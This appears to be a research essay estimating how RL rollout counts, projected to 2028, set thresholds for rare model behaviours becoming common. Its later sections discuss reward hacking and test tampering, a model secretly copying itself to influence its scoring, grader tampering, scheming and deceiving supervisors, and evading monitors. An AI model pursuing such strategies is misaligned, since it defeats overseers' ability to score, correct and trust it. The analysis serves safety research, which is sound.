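Two sets of responses from the same base model would also differ. The share of samples that are the only one of their kind is a standard estimate of the chance that the next sample will be of a new kind. If two of the 16 base responses each used a method that no other response used, we would expect about 12.5% of further base responses to use an unseen method, which would roughly match the 12.7% without any effect of RL. Two is probably a high guess, since the average is only 3.24 methods per question, but the gap between RL and ordinary variation could still be small.

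In one of their examples, a programming question asked for the places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search, a faster way to search a sorted list. That difference can't be chance, so RL made binary search more common on this question, but the base model's rate could have been anywhere from nearly zero to about 17%. The base model also knew the technique well, since it used binary search in half of its responses to another question in the same comparison.

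*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) gives further evidence that RL mostly works with methods a model already has. Its experiments identified five stable reasoning strategies in a pretrained model. During standard RL, some of these became the model's defaults, while others became harder to elicit even with explicit instructions.

### Can RL models solve problems that their base models can't?

A larger dispute concerns Pass@N at large N. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on maths, coding and visual questions. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its RL version with 128 attempts per problem.

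Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one response contained valid reasoning. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't teach it new ones.

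If that is right, most of the measured gains started from behaviour that was fairly common. A problem that the base model solves within 128 attempts usually has a success rate of around 1% or more, so even a modest RL run would sample correct solutions often. These results therefore leave open whether RL can also amplify successes that initially occur once in a million attempts.

The test also misses the rarest behaviour. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A solution that depends on a token outside that set could never appear, however many attempts the model made. Cheng and colleagues used similar settings for their tests but trained at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, so RL could sample solutions that their tests of the base model would miss.

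Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reported that prolonged RL training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues, who describe the result, found a similar pattern in their own runs, with the largest gains on tasks that the base model rarely solved. They gave every model 1,024 attempts per problem, before and after RL on maths alone:

| Test | Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
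|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet (planning) | Qwen3-14B | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34% | 51% |
| BoxNet (planning) | Gemma 3 12B | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Qwen3-14B | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Gemma 3 12B | 24.4% | 27.8% | 80% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Qwen3-14B | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 (maths) | Qwen3-14B | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

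In maths, Pass@1024 often fell while Pass@1 rose, as Yue and colleagues had found. The falls were small enough that they could easily be luck. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 came from two of the 30 questions. The base model had solved one of them in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in one.

BoxNet, in which a model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, gives stronger evidence of rare successes becoming common. Gemma's base model failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts, so its success rate was probably below 0.29%. After RL, it solved that puzzle in 749 of 1,024 attempts, or 73%. This was an extreme case, since that puzzle accounts for about three-quarters of the correct responses Gemma gained on the 14 puzzles it newly solved. The other 13 averaged about 20 successes each, or 2%.

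The model practised only maths during this training, so no BoxNet attempt earned a reward. The successes must have become more common because RL changed more general habits, such as keeping track of several goals. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen coverage by reweighting strategies the model already has, so a higher Pass@N does not prove that a strategy is new.

In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that takes images as input failed every maze with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts per maze. After RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which relies on automatic checks, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The researchers concluded that the base model could not produce a valid solution in any number of attempts. But 512 failures on one maze are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6%, and skills learned on simpler mazes could have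 raised the rate on harder ones.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why Pass@N falls even when a model learns to solve new problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for 20 passes over the same problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can barely raise Pass@256. But that training can make the model's answers less varied and leave it less able to solve other problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

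Despite the fall, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though a larger number of previously solvable ones dropped out. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would make no update from such a group, but their reward scores a failure as −1. Their updates can presumably make the failed answers less likely and so shift probability to answers the model hasn't tried yet. If so, RL can make a success more likely before any attempt has succeeded.

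These results are hard to reconcile with *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), which reports that early RL can narrow the range of problems a model solves and that prolonged training then widens it. Chen and colleagues saw new solutions early and net losses later. Their later training repeated the same problems, so the effect of a longer run may depend on whether it includes new ones.

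The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rough consensus that fits most of this evidence: RL mainly improves selection on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and it may unlock new behaviour on tasks just beyond the model's reach. For rare behaviour, "just beyond reach" covers starting rates from perhaps 1 in 100 down to somewhere below 1 in 1,000. Tests with 1,024 attempts per problem cannot measure much lower rates.

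### Cheating that spread during training

Reward hacking became dominant during training in both the proxy-reward experiment and Wu and Tang's study of test tampering. These cases show that a hack can spread quickly, but they are weak evidence about hacks that start out rare. Tampering was common in Wu and Tang's models from the first step, and the starting rate of the version that eventually became dominant is unknown.

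After seeing reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's second RL stage, or about 200,000 attempts. The company does not report how often reward hacking occurred before or after training. A reward model's biases often concern ordinary features of an answer, such as its length or tone, so responses that exploited them were probably common from the start.

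In the experiments with flawed tests, researchers also built the loophole into the tasks, which gave the models many more chances to discover it. A hack that became common in one of these experiments could therefore stay rare in a production run of the same size, even with the same prior probability, if few of that run's tasks had the loophole.

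## How fast are the thresholds falling, and do they reach extreme strategies?

In a 2026 frontier run of roughly 225 million rollouts, a behaviour that could occur on any prompt will probably appear at least once if its prior probability is above 1 in 75 million. By 2028 that sampling threshold will probably fall to between 1 in 160 million and 1 in 1.2 billion. At that pace, it would take 20 years or more for a model to find a plan of ten unlikely steps by chance alone. But models can find plans in other ways, so the thresholds offer less protection against extreme strategies than they seem to.

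### What sets the pace

Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the rollout count, N, so they fall as fast as N rises:

growth in N = growth in RL compute × fall in compute per token ÷ growth in tokens per rollout

The estimated 2026 frontier run uses about 1,700 times as many FLOP as R1-Zero, with 1,000 times the GPU-hours on chips assumed to be 1.7 times as fast. Each token takes about 5.4 times as much compute, because the model has 200 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, and each rollout is about 7.7 times as long. Dividing 1,700 by 5.4 and 7.7 gives roughly 40 times as many rollouts.

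Compute per token therefore rose over this period. The cost of a given ability still fell in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example because models wrote fewer tokens. Developers also tend to run RL on their newest models, which are often larger than earlier ones.

Rollout length is the hardest term to predict. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimated that attempts in o1-era training were more than 10,000 tokens long. He guessed that training on tasks at the edge of o3's abilities, which take a person about an hour and a half, would need more than a million output tokens per attempt. If the agent rollouts in the 2026 estimate were that long, instead of 200,000 tokens, the same compute would produce about 54 million rollouts instead of 225 million.

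Ord also cited the research group METR, which found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every seven months. If rollouts lengthened at the same rate, they would grow 3.3-fold a year, so quadrupling compute over that year would yield only 1.2 times as many rollouts. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. If rollouts lengthened that fast, their number would halve every year even if compute quadrupled annually. Developers can avoid this by continuing to train on many short problems, but those give a model few chances to try anything elaborate.

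### The thresholds from 2025 to 2028

RL compute at a leading developer might grow twofold, fourfold or tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase in compute keeps producing about 3.5 times as many rollouts, N will grow about 1.5-fold, 2.1-fold or 3.5-fold a year. The last three rows of the table assume instead that compute per rollout stops rising, so N grows as fast as compute.

| Run | Rollouts | Sampling threshold | Reinforcement threshold |
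|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, early 2025 | 5.3 million | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 53,000 |
| Frontier run, 2026 | 225 million | 1 in 75 million | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 2028, low growth | 480 million | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 4.8 million |
| 2028, middle growth | 1.0 billion | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 2028, high growth | 2.8 billion | 1 in 920 million | 1 in 27 million |
| 2028, low growth, constant compute per rollout | 900 million | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 9 million |
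| 2028, middle growth, constant compute per rollout | 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 36 million |
| 2028, high growth, constant compute per rollout | 22.5 billion | 1 in 7.5 billion | 1 in 220 million |

Only the R1-Zero rollout count comes from disclosed settings. The 2026 count could plausibly be from 30 million to 1.3 billion, which puts that year's sampling threshold between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 430 million. That 43-fold uncertainty is larger than the growth from 2026 to 2028 in every projection but the last. The 2026 estimate may also be low because it uses the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. The first two rows compare an open developer's run with an estimate for a much richer company, so the gap between them doesn't measure a trend.

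The reinforcement threshold assumes that each rewarded appearance raises a behaviour's odds by 1%. In the text games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model needed about 35 expected successful groups for a 50% chance of learning a rare action. Either adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model or dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation raised that number by about half, and DeepSeek's recipe does both. A requirement of about 50 successes would put the 2026 threshold near 1 in 4.5 million, about half the prior probability in the table. The models in those games were tiny, so the agreement between the two estimates could be luck.

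The same experiments support the idea that the threshold falls in proportion to N. The researchers estimate that making the rare tool switch ten times rarer would raise the budget needed for even odds from about four times the original to about 40 times, but they didn't test this.

The thresholds in the table are for behaviours that every prompt allows. If only 1% of rollouts allow a behaviour, the 2026 thresholds are 1 in 750,000 for sampling and 1 in 22,000 for reinforcement.

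### How long would a 100,000-fold fall take?

A fall of five orders of magnitude would take the sampling threshold from 1 in 75 million to 1 in 7.5 trillion. The time this needs depends almost entirely on how fast N grows:

| Growth in N per year | What would produce it | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a 100,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Low compute growth, costlier rollouts | 5.7 years | 28 years |
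| 2 times | Middle compute growth, costlier rollouts | 3.3 years | 17 years |
| 4 times | Middle compute growth, constant compute per rollout | 1.7 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | High compute growth, constant compute per rollout | 1 year | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | Tenfold compute growth every four months, constant compute per rollout | 4 months | 1.7 years |

The last row assumes that growth continued at the rate of the jump from o1 to o3, which no developer could have sustained for 1.7 years. Based on figures in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, RL compute in early 2025 could grow only 100- to 1,000-fold before it matched the largest training runs. Even if compute per rollout stayed constant, the fast phase could therefore lower the thresholds only by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

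At the 2026 estimate's compute per rollout, a 100,000-fold increase in rollouts would take 10 trillion H100-hours, which would cost $20 trillion at $2 an hour. Most of the fall would have to come from cheaper chips and more efficient training.

### Why chance won't find a long plan

Some strategies are much more elaborate than a coding shortcut. A model might copy itself to an outside computer, hide the copy, and use it to influence how its training is scored. If a plan needs k steps and the model takes each one with probability a, independently of the others, the plan's prior probability is a^k. With steps of 1 in 100, starting from the 2026 sampling threshold:

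| Number of steps | Prior probability | Years until sampled if N doubles every year | Years until sampled if N grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | Already sampled | Already sampled |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 trillion | 14 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 in 10^16 | 27 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 40 | 12 |

Each extra step requires 100 times as many rollouts, so even large increases in N add few steps. R1-Zero had enough rollouts to sample three steps. The 2026 run, with 42 times as many, falls just short of four. Every projection for 2028 reaches four steps but not five.

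*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of RL methods, describes the same problem in ordinary reasoning, where the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the number of steps. This is an obstacle for developers, but it may also keep RL from reaching dangerous strategies.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applied a version of this argument to AI risk. Theorems guarantee that some RL algorithms eventually find the highest-scoring behaviour, but only under conditions that include trying everything. Turner argued that real systems never meet those conditions, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so developers won't build one that explores this way. He concluded that the theorems give no reason to expect an agent to discover that it could seize control of its own reward, and that RL strengthens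 whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived.

Measurements of individual tokens fit this picture. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a model's output where RL had changed its probabilities the most. Under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, only about 5% of the tokens the trained model preferred at those points had a probability below 1% before RL. Under another recipe, almost none did. But this is weak evidence about whole strategies, because a series of fairly ordinary tokens can form a very rare plan. For example, the probability of making five choices with a 2% chance each is about 1 in 300 million.

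RL can also shrink the range of things a model tries. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) tracked words such as "but", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which often introduce a change of approach. Under standard GRPO, the model stopped sampling these words when their probability was low. A bonus for more varied output, the usual remedy, did little to reverse this.

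Developers have a commercial reason to loosen this limit, because it also keeps useful strategies out of reach. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for rewarding a model when it does something new, but says it is unclear which exploration methods would work at the scale of modern models. Such a bonus would make rare behaviour more common without increasing N. It would also reward harmful new behaviour unless the developer found a way to exclude it.

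### Steps that earn rewards of their own

The multiplication in the table assumes that the plan is rewarded only when it is complete. If each of ten steps increases reward on its own, RL can reinforce them one at a time. At a 1% gain per success, that would take about 100,000 rollouts in all, a small fraction of any large run. Sampling the complete plan by chance would take 3 × 10^20 rollouts.

The partial-credit experiment by Clay and colleagues shows that this works on a single maths problem. The model also combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the researchers' own, so it was not just copying theirs. But in the film-quotation task, a model that already knew the quotation did worse with partial credit than with all-or-nothing scoring, probably because near misses scored almost as well as the exact words. Similarly, a model could settle for a mild shortcut that scores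 well and never reach the extreme version.

Training on long tasks will probably involve more partial credit. A pass-or-fail grade gives little information, and Ord suggests intermediate scores as one way around this. A developer that adopts them to make day-long tasks trainable also creates more points at which a bad habit can be rewarded.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argued that a system can reach harmful behaviour in small steps when its reward depends only on what it visibly does, as in nearly all RL on language models. No grader catches every small deception, so some go unpunished and become more common. Flattering a supervisor differs only by degrees from manipulating them, as does leaving out an awkward detail from covering one's tracks, so the system never has to jump straight to an extreme strategy.

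This argument is a good answer to the claim that long plans are unreachable, but it works only if every step beats the alternatives. Copying files to an outside computer doesn't help a model fix a bug. If the copying uses up time or trips a monitor, rollouts that include it score below their group's average, and RL makes it rarer. Byrnes later gave the passage less emphasis after objections from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes also granted that AI assistants of similar ability might stop a system in training from getting far through these steps, though he still expected it to end up wanting to break rules whenever it could do so undetected.

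The dispute therefore depends on whether graders reliably catch the early steps. If they do, the staircase has gaps and the multiplication applies again. The flawed environments that Anthropic found in 2026 suggest that graders often miss things, but they don't show that the faults form a path towards an extreme strategy.

### Priors that change between models

A behaviour's prior probability can change from one model to the next, because each new model starts from different training data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that RL can teach a useful skill only if the model already has some chance of producing the right solution, so developers pay experts for many worked examples. The essay estimates that suppliers of this data earn billions of dollars a year, so raising priors directly is evidently worth a great deal to developers. As the film-quotation experiment showed, fine-tuning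 can change priors much faster than growth in N lowers the thresholds.

The same could happen by accident. Developers often train new models on the outputs of earlier ones. If those outputs include rollouts that earned high scores through a trick nobody noticed, the next model starts out more likely to use the trick. Written accounts of AI misbehaviour may also end up in pretraining data, although developers can filter them out.

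Continuing RL from one model to the next has a similar effect, because the relevant N is then the total number of rollouts across all the runs. Suppose a behaviour starts at 1 in 10 million, each rewarded appearance raises its odds by 1%, and nothing lowers them. A run of 225 million rollouts would contain about 25 examples and make the behaviour about 29% more likely. That run alone would be below the reinforcement threshold, but if the developer kept training the same model, the behaviour would become common during the fifth such run.

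In experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, splitting one budget into several fresh starts made success less likely, since each restart threw away earlier progress. Nine of 10 seeds learned the rare switch with one run, compared with 3 of 10 with eight short runs from the same base model. Repeating problems during training also helped. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch on separate test problems had grown 2.5-fold in runs that repeated each problem eight times, but had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value in runs without repeats. Four such falls in a row would reduce the probability to about a quarter of its original value.

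Developers can also push priors down deliberately. When Clay and colleagues trained four models to avoid the quotation and then rewarded them for producing it, none produced it in 10,000 samples. Deception would be much harder to suppress than a 14-word string, because a model could deceive in many different words. Whether priors for extreme strategies rise or fall between generations therefore depends on developers' choices of data and training, most of which outsiders can't see.

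### Plans that come from reasoning

The most serious weakness of the limited-exploration argument is its assumption that each step happens independently by chance. A person who decides to rob a bank arranges the car, the mask and the escape route because they all serve that goal.

The same applies to a capable model. Suppose it considers tampering with its grader in 1 in 1,000 rollouts, goes ahead in 1 in 100 of those, and succeeds in 1 in 10 attempts. The strategy's prior is then 1 in a million, however many steps it takes. R1-Zero's run would have contained about five examples, too few to make the strategy common at a 1% gain each. The 2026 run would contain at least 225, enough to carry it past the reinforcement threshold if every prompt allowed it. The three probabilities are invented, but the example shows how reasoning can shrink a gap of many orders of magnitude until two years of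 growth in N would close it.

Real models have already carried out long plans of this kind. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during security tests. Ten independent guesses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being right, would all succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, so those agents were clearly not guessing. But the tests called for hacking skills, so the break-ins are poor evidence of how often a model would try the same thing on an ordinary coding task.

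Researchers disagree about where such reasoning would lead. In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually do better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expected training to select for systems that choose actions this way. Turner's argument has a gap here because he had not yet analysed what happens when a pretrained language model, which already knows about rewards and training, goes into RL.

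Byrnes replied that a smart enough agent might refuse to explore. An agent that cares about finishing tasks could see that trying to game its reward would change what it cares about, and avoid it, as people avoid addictive drugs. Christiano answered that this could produce an agent devoted to the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, added that when humans give the ratings, an agent can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Because this holds for almost every prompt, RL would often sample and reinforce the habit. Byrnes thought other features of training could outweigh a slight difference in reward.

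If Christiano and Finnveden are right, an extreme strategy would never have to occur during training. RL would reinforce a general habit of pursuing reward, and the model could apply it to a new situation later. The theory of Cheng and colleagues gives a formula for this kind of spread. For a strategy z and a prompt x′ that was not in the training set:

new probability of z on x′ ∝ old probability of z on x′ × the product over training prompts of (new ÷ old probability of z on that prompt)^c

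Here c measures how closely the model's internal representation of x′ overlaps with that of the training prompt. Suppose a strategy has a probability of 1 in a trillion on x′, and RL has made it 10,000 times more likely on each of five training prompts with an overlap of 0.5. Each prompt contributes a factor of 10,000^0.5, or 100, and the five factors multiply to 10 billion. The strategy's probability on x′ rises to about 1 in 100, compared with a strategy whose training probabilities stayed the same, without any rollouts on x′.

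The formula relies on strong assumptions, including a fixed set of strategies shared by all prompts and internal representations that don't change during RL. Under the formula, a strategy that becomes rarer in training can also become rarer on similar prompts. Ord expects RL to spread skills less widely than pretraining did, because each attempt teaches the model so little. He gives the example of early game-playing systems, in which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Language models have shown wider transfer, but Cheng and colleagues found that RL on maths made their models better at some unrelated tasks and worse at others.

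Shah argued that scheming to gain power should appeal to a model only if it brings rewards before the grader scores the rollout, and that window is short in current training. He thought Byrnes should have concluded that such scheming might happen, not that it was bound to. Byrnes accepted that his claims were weaker for language models trained with automatic checks than for the brain-like systems he mainly had in mind. But he noted that people form plans that reach far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, such as his ten-year-old's thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expected the window to grow to a year or even ten years, because the most valuable work takes that long.

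### Where the arithmetic settles the question

For some strategies, these numbers are enough to predict the outcome. A model that knows nothing about its situation and gets no partial reward will not put together ten separate steps that each have a 1-in-100 chance, in 2026 or 2028, under any of the projected growth rates. But a general habit that starts in 1 in 10,000 rollouts, fits any prompt and scores well above the other rollouts in its group will almost certainly spread in a frontier run, unless something else in training suppresses it.

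Growth in N matters most for behaviours with priors between roughly 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10 million. At a 1% gain per success, R1-Zero's run was too short to make behaviours in this range common. The 2026 run could make those with priors above 1 in 2.2 million common, and under middle growth a 2028 run could do so for nearly all of them. Rare reasoning about the grader might fall in this range, as it does in the invented example.

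Nobody knows which extreme strategies have priors above the threshold, and sampling a model before RL can't easily settle this. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour's prior is below 1 in 75 million, a developer would need about 225 million samples in which the behaviour never appeared, as many as there are rollouts in the run. If only particular prompts elicited the behaviour, the samples would have to include those prompts in the same proportion as the run does.

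Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the probability of the rare action directly from the model at each decision point, which let them measure actions as rare as 1 in 100,000. Their games had a short list of valid moves, so they could name the action in advance, but there are too many ways to deceive a supervisor for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities.
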